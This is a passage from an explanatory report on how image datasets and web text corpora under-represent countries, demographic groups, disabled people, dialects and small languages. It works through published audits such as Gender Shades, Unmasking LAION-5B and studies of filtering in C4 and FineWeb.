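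Anyone who knows s and f can reverse the formula, but their values may differ between datasets. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, the FairFace classifier labelled 57% to 61% of the faces male, while DeepFace labelled more than 70% of the same faces male. The published gender accuracies are 94% for FairFace and 97% for DeepFace. If each classifier made errors at its published rate, equally for men and women, the true male share would be at most 63% according to FairFace's results and at least 71% according to DeepFace's. At least one classifier must therefore be less accurate on these faces than its published rate, or make errors more often on one gender than the other. The margin of error from sampling was only half a percentage point, so a larger sample wouldn't resolve the discrepancy. The two classifiers also gave different results on whether Black women were under-represented relative to the overall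 shares of women and Black people.

Labelling errors affect measured associations too. If a classifier mislabels 10% of each gender at random, the share of women among the 1,000 "happy" faces in the earlier example falls from 70% to 66%, which makes the stereotype look weaker than it is. Errors that depend on the setting can make an association look stronger. When annotators had trouble making out the gender of a person on an outdoor sports field, they chose "male" 2.9 times as often as "female", so some of the measured link between men and sport may come from the annotators' assumptions.

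## Which places and people image datasets leave out

Most image collections don't record where their photographs come from, so researchers who want to count images by country have to work out the locations first.

### Photographs by country

Shankar, Halpern and colleagues published an early count of dataset images by country in *No Classification without Representation* (2017). Using metadata and accompanying text, they identified the country for about 2 million of the 9 million photographs in Open Images, and for a smaller share of ImageNet's 14 million. The United States supplied 32% of the located photographs in Open Images and about 45% of those in ImageNet. In Open Images, 60% came from six countries in North America and Europe. China and India have over a third of the world's people, but together they supplied about 3% of the located images in each collection.

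Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that the photographs with a known location may not be typical of the rest, but this would not easily explain such a large skew. India has about 18% of the world's people but accounts for only 2% of the photographs with a known location. For India to account for 18% of Open Images as a whole, more than a fifth of the 7 million photographs without a location would have to come from there.

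To see whether the gap affected classifiers, Shankar and colleagues asked workers in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures that matched certain labels and showed a community they identified with. A classifier trained on ImageNet often labelled their pictures of bridegrooms "chain mail". In a second test, which used web images from 15 countries, a classifier trained on Open Images was consistently confident about American bridegrooms but much less consistent about those from Ethiopia and Pakistan. Both sets of pictures came from tools, such as web search, that rely partly on image classifiers. Pictures that those tools failed to recognise would never have been included, so the tests may understate the problem.

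*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six recognition systems, five of them commercial, on photographs of 117 kinds of household item. The photographs came not from web search but from Dollar Street, a collection for which photographers visited 264 homes in 54 countries and recorded each household's income. A system was counted as correct if human raters judged that any of its top five answers matched the item. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500, and about 15 percentage points higher for items from the United States than for items from Somalia or Burkina Faso. All six systems labelled a picture of soap from a home in Nepal as food.

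DeVries and colleagues suggest two causes. One is geography. They mapped the Flickr photographs in ImageNet, COCO and Open Images and found far too few from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia for their populations. The other is language. Dataset makers usually search for images tagged with words from an English list, which misses images tagged in other languages and things that have no English name. Even a word with an exact translation can bring up different pictures. A Flickr search for "wedding" in Hindi returns weddings that look quite different from those in an English search.

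The evidence for these causes is indirect, because only one of the six systems was known to have trained entirely on public data. Some of the errors also come from Dollar Street's labels, which name some items by their use. A pot that keeps food cool may be labelled "refrigerator", so a system that answers "pot" is marked wrong. But the drop in accuracy appeared in all six systems, and further results suggested that income mattered beyond its link with geography. A dataset with the right number of photographs from each country could therefore still leave out most of the poorer homes.

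### Reading locations from captions

Web-scale datasets are too large to label by hand, and their images rarely have reliable location data, but their captions often name a place. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) uses these place names to count images by country in DataComp, Conceptual Captions and the English part of Re-LAION, a 2024 re-release of LAION with safety fixes.

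They chose 20 things found all over the world. Nine are buildings or rooms (house, apartment, bedroom, kitchen, toilet, living room, office, hotel and shop) and six are landscapes (mountain, hill, lake, beach, island and valley). The other five are cars, roads, jewellery, wedding dresses and flags. For each one, they sampled up to a million captions containing the word from each collection.

Matching captions against a list of place names works badly. "Buffalo" may be a city or an animal, and there is a Cambridge in both England and Massachusetts. Basu and colleagues instead used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash in three steps:

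1. The model extracts any place name from the caption.
2. A search retrieves the ten closest matches from GeoNames, a database of places and their countries.
3. The model reads the caption again, together with those matches, and names a country or answers "no".

They measured precision, the share of the model's country labels that are correct, and recall, the share of captions with a known country that it labels correctly. On 5,000 LAION captions they had labelled themselves, precision was 0.91 and recall 0.93. A method that works well for Paris may fail for small towns in poor countries, so they also tested it on 1,665 Wikipedia sentences about cities in ten countries with small economies, including Tuvalu, Yemen and Botswana. Precision there was 0.95 and recall 0.91. On captions containing the names of about 57,000 places worldwide, simple name matching had a precision of 0.24, compared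 with 0.97 for the three-step method. Errors in reading place names are therefore unlikely to explain a large shortage of images from poorer countries.

A caption may mention a house when the picture shows only the people who live there. To remove such images, Basu and colleagues showed about 600 images for each of the 20 things to three paid workers, who marked whether the thing was visible. They then trained a support vector machine to predict the majority answer from CLIP's representation of each image. On F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, the filter averaged 0.88, compared with 0.69 for CLIP without this training.

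### Where the captioned images come from

Averaged over the three collections, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada account for 48.0% of captions that name a place. Africa accounts for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%, but Africa is more underrepresented relative to its population. It has nearly a fifth of the world's people, so its representation ratio (share of captions divided by share of population) is about 0.2. South America has about a twentieth of the world's people and a ratio of about 0.35.

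The three collections have similar gaps. In Re-LAION, 77.2% of the captions that name a place refer to 15 countries, and 12 of the top 15 countries are the same in all three collections, so combining them would do little to fill the gaps.

A country's number of images has a correlation of 0.82 with its nominal GDP, the total size of its economy. In Re-LAION, the correlations with population (0.26), GDP per person (0.22) and number of internet users (0.34) are much weaker. A few very large economies, above all the United States, may account for much of the 0.82. For images of houses, the correlation with GDP is only 0.28. Europe has 61% of the house captions, twice its usual share, and one sample caption advertises a detached house for sale in Rochester. These figures may reflect property listings more than the world's houses.

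Basu and colleagues also translated Spanish, Greek, Hindi and Japanese captions from Re-LAION into English and ran the same count. The table shows each continent's share of the captions that name a place, in percent:

| Captions | North America | South America | Europe | Asia | Africa | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-LAION, English | 42.8 | 1.6 | 30.8 | 16.7 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| DataComp, English | 33.6 | 1.9 | 39.2 | 17.4 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
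| Conceptual Captions, English | 36.9 | 1.8 | 28.6 | 22.0 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| Re-LAION, Spanish | 18.0 | 26.4 | 40.9 | 11.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Re-LAION, Greek | 20.2 | 3.6 | 47.4 | 21.6 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Re-LAION, Hindi | 2.8 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 92.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Re-LAION, Japanese | 14.7 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 70.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

South America's share rises from under 2% with English captions to 26.4% with Spanish ones, which supports the idea that building datasets from English words contributes to the geographic skew. Africa's share stays below 4% in every row, but few Africans speak any of the four added languages, so the table doesn't show what captions in Arabic, French or Swahili would add. The Hindi row is less reliable than the others because only five of the 20 things had enough Hindi captions to count.

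More images of a country don't always mean more varied ones. Basu and colleagues calculated a Vendi score, which measures variety, for each country's images of each subject, such as roads. In Re-LAION, the score's average correlation with the number of images was a moderate 0.54. Norway's 715 road images scored 8.8, while Mexico's 274 scored 14.0. Norway's mostly showed roads through scenery, and Mexico's also showed people and vehicles. The captions on Mexico's images often mentioned police and migrants, so variety doesn't necessarily mean a fair portrayal.

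### Comparison with real-world counts

An even split between countries makes little sense as a target for pictures of beaches, because some countries have no coast. For eight of the things pictured, Basu and colleagues compared each country's share of the Re-LAION images with an estimate of its share in the real world. They called a country over-represented if its share of images was at least 1.5 times its real share, and under-represented if its share of images was less than two-thirds of its real share.

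| Thing | Real-world reference | Countries under-represented | Countries over-represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | Number of households | 47.5% | 14.5% |
| Car | Motor vehicles | 47.1% | 21.1% |
| Road | Size of road network | 23.9% | 38.0% |
| Hotel | UN tourism statistics | 37.3% | 21.0% |
| Beach | Length of coastline | 39.1% | 36.9% |
| Island | Number of islands | 4.9% | 42.9% |
| Mountain | Average elevation | 56.2% | 14.1% |
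| Jewellery | Jewellery exports | 14.1% | 70.8% |
| Average | | 33.8% | 32.4% |

The United States was consistently over-represented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often under-represented.

Some of the references are much better than others. Household numbers are a sensible guide to where houses are. Jewellery exports measure trade, and people wear jewellery in countries that export hardly any, which helps explain why 70.8% of countries seem over-represented. Average elevation ignores a country's size. The averages in the last row combine good and poor references and count Tuvalu as heavily as India, so the rows for houses and cars are more informative. In both, nearly half of all countries have less than two-thirds of their real share.

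### What captions don't reveal

All these percentages exclude captions that name no place, which make up 55% of the Re-LAION sample, 58% of the DataComp sample and 58% of the Conceptual Captions sample. Captions for indoor subjects omit the place most often. In Re-LAION, 83% of kitchen captions and 86% of wedding-dress captions name no place, compared with 13% of island captions.

If about 43% of captions name a place and 48% of those name the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, then about 21% of all captions name one of the three. The other 57% name no place, so the true share of images from these countries could be anywhere from 21% to 78%. It's probably not near either end, but nobody knows whether the three countries are more or less common among the images without a named place. An American shop writing for American customers has little reason to mention the country, so the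 48% may be too low.

A caption may also name a place where the photograph wasn't taken. One sample caption describes a framed American flag, and the method would count that image as from the United States wherever the flag was hanging. Captions also usually omit who took the picture, so a tourist's photograph of a Kenyan beach counts the same as a resident's. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research on Flickr which found that web images of African countries often reflect a Western perspective instead of a local one.

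Identifying a photograph's country from the image itself is currently less reliable than using its caption. Basu and colleagues compared the countries named in captions with estimates from GeoCLIP, a model that predicts where a photograph was taken. The two matched for 40% of images of houses, 20% of kitchens and 10% of jewellery. Combining captions and images might work better, but the result would be hard to check because the datasets don't include the photographs' true locations.

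### Objects missing from the list of labels

Counting the same 20 things everywhere can't reveal things that exist in only some places. Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, instead classified objects by what people use them for. People everywhere sleep on something, for example, but it may be a bed, a straw mat or a woven cot called a charpai. The researchers used AI models to relabel Dollar Street by function and name the object in each picture, then corrected 1,458 of the names by hand.

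They then took the 100 objects that appeared least often, such as calabashes and earthen pots, and looked for them in the official label lists of seven datasets. COCO's 80 labels included two of the objects, and ImageNet's 1,000 labels included eight. Open Images, with nearly 20,000 labels, included 61. GeoDE, which was designed to be geographically diverse, included none. Thirty-four of the objects had no label in any of the seven datasets.

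These figures partly reflect the length of each list, since a dataset with only 40 labels, such as GeoDE, had little room for rare objects. A dataset can also contain pictures of an object it has no label for. All 100 objects came from Dollar Street's photographs, but its label list included only five of them. For a model that learns from labels, a mislabelled object may be worse than a missing one. If the label "refrigerator" covers clay pots, cool boxes and refrigerators, the model can't learn to tell them apart.

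### The make-up of face benchmarks

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known study of who is missing from face datasets. It examined benchmarks, the datasets that companies and researchers use to test their systems. Buolamwini and Gebru classified people by skin type rather than race, because racial categories vary between countries and cover a wide range of appearances. They used the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess the risk of skin cancer, and called types I to III "lighter" and types IV to VI "darker".

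IJB-A, a US government benchmark intended to be geographically diverse, contained 500 public figures, 79.6% of whom had lighter skin. In Adience, a benchmark for classifying gender and age, 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. Women with darker skin made up 4.4% of IJB-A and 7.4% of Adience. Labeled Faces in the Wild, an older benchmark of celebrities, was an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% White.

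Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. In April and May 2017 they used the portraits to test commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a face as male or female. The table gives the share of each group that the systems got wrong:

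| System | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Neither skin type nor gender alone explains these results. Face++ misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women but hardly any darker-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be correlated with face shapes, or with ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the training data.

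The make-up of the older benchmarks helps explain how such large gaps could go unnoticed. If the systems kept the error rates in the table but were tested on IJB-A's mix of people, Microsoft's overall error would fall from 6.3% to 2.2%, Face++'s from 10.0% to 3.3% and IBM's from 12.1% to 5.1%.

Picture quality is another possible explanation, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African portraits, which were consistent and included people with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of the darker women and nobody else. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter women, so the true error rate for lighter women could still be as high as about 10%. But the gap is too wide for chance to explain, and the other two systems showed the same pattern.

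The study shows that the benchmarks contained few darker-skinned women and that the systems were least accurate on this group. It doesn't establish that unbalanced training data caused the errors, because none of the companies said what data they had used. The results are from 2017 and don't show how accurate such products are today.

### Faces in LAION-5B

The benchmarks in *Gender Shades* had a few thousand people at most. *Unmasking LAION-5B* covers one of the largest public image collections, which developers have used to train many image generators. The study uses a random sample of 1,004,277 image URLs, about half from the English part and half from the multilingual part.

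Only 464,161 of the images, less than half the sample, could still be downloaded and matched the original records. The researchers used a program called RetinaFace to find faces in them, and had 79,902 after dropping any smaller than 48 by 48 pixels. If shops delete their pictures sooner than newspapers do, for example, the surviving images would differ from those that earlier models trained on.

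The researchers used FairFace and DeepFace to estimate each person's age, gender and race, and a third classifier, Emo-AffectNet, to label facial expressions. The classifiers make many errors. FairFace's published accuracy is 60% for age group, 93.7% for race on White faces and 75.4% for race on other faces. DeepFace's age estimates are off by 4.65 years on average, and it identifies race correctly 68% of the time. Emo-AffectNet labels about 66% of expressions correctly.

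According to both demographic classifiers, the collection has male and White majorities, people aged 20 to 39 dominate it, and Black, Indian and Latino people have less than an equal share. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which used different labelling methods on a smaller LAION collection, also found more male than female content.

The classifiers' results differed in much of the detail. FairFace labeled the largest number of people as in their twenties, while DeepFace labeled more as in their thirties. FairFace also labeled more people as Middle Eastern and fewer as Asian than DeepFace did.

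The multilingual part of the collection was only slightly more diverse by race and age than the English part, and it was even more male. The difference is smaller than one might expect from how much the caption language changed the mix of places. But the two counts measure different things, and the multilingual part includes other European languages, whose captions may well lean towards Europe as the Greek ones do.

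Gender and age were the most consistently linked traits. Women were over-represented among younger people and men among older people. The crossover came at age 30 in FairFace's labels and at 40 in those from DeepFace, which tends to give older ages. Both classifiers also labelled fewer people as Middle Eastern women than the separate shares of women and Middle Eastern people would predict. Ducher's Z for this group was −0.32 with FairFace's labels, or about 32% fewer than expected.

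For facial expressions, the strongest links were with gender. Men were over-represented among faces labelled "anger" and "disgust", and women among those labelled "happiness". The Z for men and anger was 0.42, and since FairFace labelled about 59% of all faces male, roughly three-quarters of the faces labelled "anger" were male. Links with race were weak and often depended on which classifier the researchers used.

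Resampling showed that chance could move these scores by only one or two hundredths, but it can't detect errors the classifiers make consistently. If Emo-AffectNet learned from data in which angry faces are mostly male, it may be more likely to label a man's face angry. Its results on age are especially doubtful. *Faces or Models?* (2026) tested other expression classifiers on FACES, a set of portraits of people of different ages. Two classifiers trained on the web dataset AffectNet recognised 90% or more of neutral expressions on young adults, but only about 30% on older adults. An audit using such a classifier would find a link between age and emotion even in a collection that had none.

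### Children and older people

Smaller face datasets have similar gaps by age. *Fairness is in the details* (2025) audited CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and found that 73% of the women were in their twenties, compared with 36% of the men. *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning* (2025) found far more adults than children or older people across the datasets it combined. Nine of those datasets came from automatic web searches and may share images, so they are not independent evidence.

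Datasets built for balance also have gaps at the extremes of age. In an audit of five widely used face datasets, *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) gave FairFace and UTKFace the highest scores for inclusiveness and diversity, but even these had gaps among children under three, people aged 70 or over and Southeast Asian people. One of the classifiers in the LAION-5B audit comes from FairFace, so the tool used to count older people may have been trained on few images of them.

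### Disability and other groups that researchers rarely count

About 16% of the world's people have a disability, according to *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (2026), a study of image generators. An image dataset could be compared with that figure, but counting the disabled people in it is much harder than counting men and women. The most common impairments among American adults are cognitive, which a photograph usually can't show, so counting wheelchairs would miss most disabled people.

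Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, counted objects instead of people. They started from things that blind and partially sighted people had filmed with their phones, and separated those that assist people with a visual impairment, such as guide canes and Braille devices, from everyday things such as keys. They then searched for the objects' names in the captions of three collections:

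| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B | DataComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 401 million | 2.3 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Mentions of disability objects | 18,326 | 70,939 | 48,672 |
| Mentions of other objects | 425,046 | 1,550,043 | 1,126,356 |

Massiceti and colleagues report that disability objects appear 16 to 17 times less often than ordinary objects. This figure is an average per search term and probably overstates the gap. They searched for about 15 names for each kind of disability object but only two for each kind of ordinary object (222 and 312 names in all). Many of the extra names for disability objects are likely to be rare, which lowers the average for those objects.

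The 222 names cover about 15 kinds of disability object, and the 312 names cover 156 kinds of ordinary object. In LAION-400M, that averages about 1,200 mentions per kind of disability object and 2,700 per kind of ordinary object, a gap of only 2.2 times. This figure is probably too low, because ordinary objects were searched for under only two names each, and searching for 15 would have found more mentions. If the extra names were no more common than the first two, the true gap would be between 2 and 17 times.

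LAION-400M and LAION-2B both contain very few mentions of disability objects. LAION-2B has nearly six times as many captions as LAION-400M but only about four times as many of these mentions, so the larger collection doesn't make up for the shortage. When Massiceti and colleagues tested 25 versions of CLIP, accuracy was 21 percentage points lower on disability objects than on other objects. Versions trained on more data did better on both, but the gap stayed about the same.

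Most of these audits also use only two gender categories, so they can't count anyone who is neither a man nor a woman. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* describes a balanced dataset whose makers wanted to include a third category but couldn't find enough data. *Unmasking LAION-5B* suggests that future audits look at body size, religious dress and social class, which its own classifiers couldn't label.

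## How filtering shapes text corpora and whom it removes

Developers create many of the gaps in text corpora after collection, when they decide which pages to keep. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) reported in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that C4's developers kept 156 billion of the 1.4 trillion English tokens they took from one Common Crawl snapshot, about 11%.

Developers have good reason to filter raw web pages, which are full of menus, cookie notices, keyword lists and gibberish. Many are also near-copies of other pages. Penedo and colleagues, who built FineWeb at the AI company Hugging Face, tested whether each filtering step helped. They trained two models with 1.7 billion parameters on each version of the data and averaged their scores on eight tests of common sense, reasoning and academic knowledge.

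### From web page to training text

Text extraction strips out a web page's code and pictures. Common Crawl supplies a text version of each page, but Penedo and colleagues found that it kept too many menus, so they extracted the text themselves with a free program called trafilatura. Models trained on the result scored higher than models trained on Common Crawl's version. Extraction can also remove a page's main content. A jeweller in Taipei, for example, might have a page with photographs of rings, a price list, a few sentences of English and a paragraph of Chinese. Extraction removes the photographs, which matter most on that page, and leaves mostly names and prices.

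Next, a language-identification program estimates how likely it is that the page is in English. The minimum score was 0.65 for FineWeb and 0.99 for C4, which used a different program. This step removes other languages, as intended, but also some English. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten common filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. With one program, CLD2, pages from Eastern Asia were 2.4 times as likely to fall below the cut-off as pages from Northern Europe. Some of the low-scoring pages mixed languages, as the jeweller's does. In others, the program mistook English for another language because the text was full of product names or foreign place names. Asian pages had the lowest English scores with all four programs tested, even after Lucy and colleagues adjusted for topic and length. They had already dropped any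 page with an English score of 0.5 or less, so the true loss is probably larger.

Heuristic rules then remove text that looks wrong. C4's filters deleted every line that had fewer than three words or didn't end in punctuation. They also dropped pages that had fewer than five sentences or contained a curly bracket, which usually means computer code. Such rules remove a lot of junk, but they also delete headings, lists and much poetry. A jeweller's page, for example, would lose its prices, and the rest might then be too short to keep.

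Penedo and colleagues tested C4's rules one at a time. The punctuation rule gave the biggest gain on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but removed about 30% of all tokens, which they thought too many. They replaced it with milder rules that drop a page if very few of its lines end in punctuation or too many are repeated or very short. Together these removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

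Deduplication removes near-copies. Penedo and colleagues split each page into overlapping runs of five words and computed 112 numbers from them, arranged in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. If the pages have a fraction s of their five-word runs in common, each number matches with probability s, so the chance of catching the pair is

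1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The deduplication method has about a 5% chance of matching two pages that are half the same, a 77% chance if they are three-quarters the same, and an almost 100% chance if they are nine-tenths the same. It keeps one page at random from each cluster of duplicates. If a jeweller and many other shops copied the manufacturer's description of a ring, only one shop's page may survive.

Removing more duplicates didn't always help. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots used for FineWeb, only 4 trillion tokens remained, and models trained on them hardly improved. In a snapshot from 2013, the text that survived was worse than the text removed, with more advertisements and keyword lists. Good pages probably stay online longer, so they were more likely to have copies in later snapshots. The researchers therefore removed duplicates only within each snapshot,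 so FineWeb can contain many copies of a page that stayed online for years but only one of a page that soon vanished.

Some developers add a quality filter, usually a trained classifier. For FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, focusing on school-level knowledge. They then trained a small classifier to imitate the scores and kept pages it rated 3 or higher.

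| Stage | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| After extraction, the English filter and basic rules | 36 trillion |
| After removing duplicates within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
| After further rules (FineWeb) | 15 trillion |
| After the educational filter (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion |

The educational filter discards more than nine-tenths of FineWeb to produce FineWeb-Edu. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 33% for one trained on the same amount of FineWeb. On ARC, a set of science questions, the FineWeb-Edu model scored 57% and the FineWeb model 46%. FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of text on education and history than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, entertainment and travel.

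Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their models only on academic benchmarks. Those benchmarks measure knowledge expressed in standard English, so a filter could remove most of the web's slang and dialect without lowering the scores.

### Telling text corpora apart

Corpora built with similar steps still differ recognisably. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, ran dataset classification on seven English corpora derived from Common Crawl. They trained a small language model, with 160 million parameters, on 160 million tokens from each corpus and tested it on 8,192 new texts from each. It distinguished C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon language models, with 74.8% accuracy, against 33.3% by chance.

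Two machine-learning researchers tried to distinguish C4 from FineWeb, using 50 texts from each, and averaged 63% accuracy. The model reached 88%, and chance is 50%. The human figure is rough, but the gap is much too large to be due to chance. The model's accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.75 between the two corpora, by the formula used for image datasets.

To find out what the model was using, Mansour and Heckel had a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite the texts, then retrained the first model on the rewritten versions.

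| What the classifier received | Accuracy on C4 and FineWeb (chance 50%) |
|---|---|
| Original text | 87.4% |
| Text rewritten sentence by sentence, with the same layout | 83.2% |
| Text rewritten more freely | 79.5% |
| Original words without line breaks or list markers | 72.4% |
| Text rewritten with as little formatting as possible | 66.0% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

Formatting is clearly a large part of what makes each corpus identifiable. C4's punctuation rule probably accounts for some of this, since it deletes the headings and list items that FineWeb keeps. But accuracy stays well above chance without formatting, so the corpora also differ in vocabulary and subject matter.

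Mansour and Heckel attribute the signatures to small differences in filtering and processing, but the age of the text may also matter. C4's crawl dates from April 2019, while FineWeb's snapshots run from 2013 to 2024, so a page about the Covid-19 pandemic can't be from C4. The experiments don't separate the two causes.

To see whether the differences affect models, Mansour and Heckel trained a 160-million-parameter model on each corpus and another on an equal mixture of all seven, using 3.2 billion tokens for each model. They measured perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 30 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 30 equally likely tokens.

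| Tested on | Trained on C4 | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on RefinedWeb | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 30.5 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 32.8 |
| FineWeb | 39.2 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| RefinedWeb | 46.1 | 38.9 | 35.1 | 37.4 |
| All seven corpora | 37.8 | 35.3 | 34.1 | 31.6 |
| Paloma, a varied outside benchmark | 55.9 | 54.3 | 47.6 | 41.2 |

On each of the seven corpora, the model trained on that corpus did best and the model trained on the mixture came second. The mixture model did best on all seven combined, although it had no more training text than the others. It also did best on Paloma, which includes tweets, computer code and academic writing, but only slightly better than a model trained on DCLM-Baseline alone, which scored 42.2. The variety of its training text may therefore not be the main reason for its result.

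Some of the differences in perplexity may also come from trivial differences in formatting. DCLM-Baseline very often has a blank line between sentences, and a model that has rarely seen this layout will predict it badly even if it predicts the words well.

A corpus's signature also appears in text generated by models trained on it. Mansour and Heckel generated text from a single starting token with three public models, each trained on a different corpus (RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline or FineWeb-Edu). A classifier trained only on the original corpora matched the output to the right corpus 89.2% of the time, compared with 89.8% for the original texts.

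In an earlier version of their paper, Mansour and Heckel called these signatures "bias". They changed the word to "fingerprint" because readers might think they meant social bias. The new term suits harmless features such as a blank line between sentences. To find out whose writing the filters remove, researchers have to examine the discarded text.

### Languages with few pages

C4 and FineWeb deliberately exclude languages other than English. Developers who want those languages have much less text to work with, and Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has "always been biased towards English content". This bias partly reflects the web itself. In August 2026, 49.5% of websites were in English and 6.0% in Spanish, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*.

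Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* lists 122 languages that each account for less than 0.1% of pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl, according to Common Crawl's statistics. That is under 2 million pages per language in a crawl of about 2 billion. The figure of 1.7 billion speakers is less certain, because the list has speaker estimates for only seven of the languages.

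The page counts miss many languages altogether. Common Crawl identifies languages with CLD2, which recognises only 160 of the several thousand that people speak. The statistics also count only each page's main language.

A multilingual corpus can be mostly English. RedPajama-V2, one of the largest open corpora, has 30 trillion tokens, and Mansour and Heckel report that 20.5 trillion of them (68%) are in English.

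Even when pages in a small language exist, developers have trouble finding them. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) recruited volunteers to label lines of web text in 109 languages and used the labels to test eight language-identification programs. GlotLID covers the most languages. Across the languages it covers, its average F1 score was 96.5 out of 100 on professionally translated sentences and 93.0 on Bible verses, but only 68.6 on the web text. CLD2 scored 79.3 on the web text but covered only 68 of the languages, compared with 96 for GlotLID.

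The high score on Bible verses is misleading, because for most small languages the Bible is GlotLID's only training text. Training on the Bible alone can also skew the resulting corpora. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues cite earlier work showing that GlotLID tends to select religious text from mixed web data, so a corpus in a small language may contain a lot of scripture and little everyday writing. Their own test probably understates the errors, because they found the web pages with existing programs, including GlotLID, and so could not include pages that all of those programs missed.

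False positives distort counts of small groups in image audits, and they also distort collections of text in rare languages. Suppose one page in 100,000 is in a given language. A program finds 90% of those pages and wrongly adds 0.006% of all other pages, which was GlotLID's average false-positive rate across 1,351 languages in the combined tests. From ten million pages, it would collect 90 correct pages and about 600 wrong ones. The developer can then discard the collection or train on text that is mostly in other languages.

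### The C4 blocklist

C4's creators also dropped every page that contained any word from a public list of "dirty" and "naughty" words. They wanted to remove offensive language, but the list was originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. The filter doesn't account for context, so it excludes pages about sex education as well as pornography.

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version built without the blocklist. The blocklist removed about 8% of pages but 21% of tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining pages roughly 430, presumably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

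They then sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 of the clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics.

Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian" and "gay", were more strongly associated with removal than the other identity terms checked. In a sample of 50 removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of these documents were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, but it also removed discussions of subjects such as same-sex marriage.

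Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested the same list alongside three other filters on sentences from a 2024 crawl. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, the list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of racist and misogynist slurs showed the opposite pattern, flagging 3.5% of the first group and 5.7% of the second. These figures don't measure how often either list flags such sentences in ordinary text, because the sample excluded every sentence that all four filters had passed.

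Two students who reviewed 500 of the sentences would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. That figure may overstate how often the filters are wrong, because Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences because different systems disagreed on them.

The blocklist's effect on dialect is harder to measure. African American English, a dialect used by many Black Americans, has its own grammar. In "he be driving", for example, "be" means that he drives habitually. Dodge and colleagues used a classifier trained on tweets to assign each page to the dialect it most resembled. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages assigned to African American English, 32% of those assigned to Hispanic-aligned English, and 6.2% of those assigned to White-aligned English.

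Later work casts doubt on the classifier's accuracy. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English to check pages that the classifier had assigned to the dialect. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages with a classifier score between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those scoring above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 42% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much African American English the blocklist removed. However, using a separate tool that detects grammatical features, Deas and colleagues did find that the blocklist made every feature of the dialect rarer.

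The blocklist also doesn't account for most of the shortage. The same classifier labels 0.07% of C4's pages as African American English, and the share would be only 0.11% without the blocklist. Population share is a poor benchmark here because many people who speak the dialect write web pages in standard English.

### Whose writing counts as high quality

A quality filter usually needs examples of good writing. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on the forum Reddit from ordinary Common Crawl pages. Pages that resembled the chosen sources were more likely to stay in the training data.

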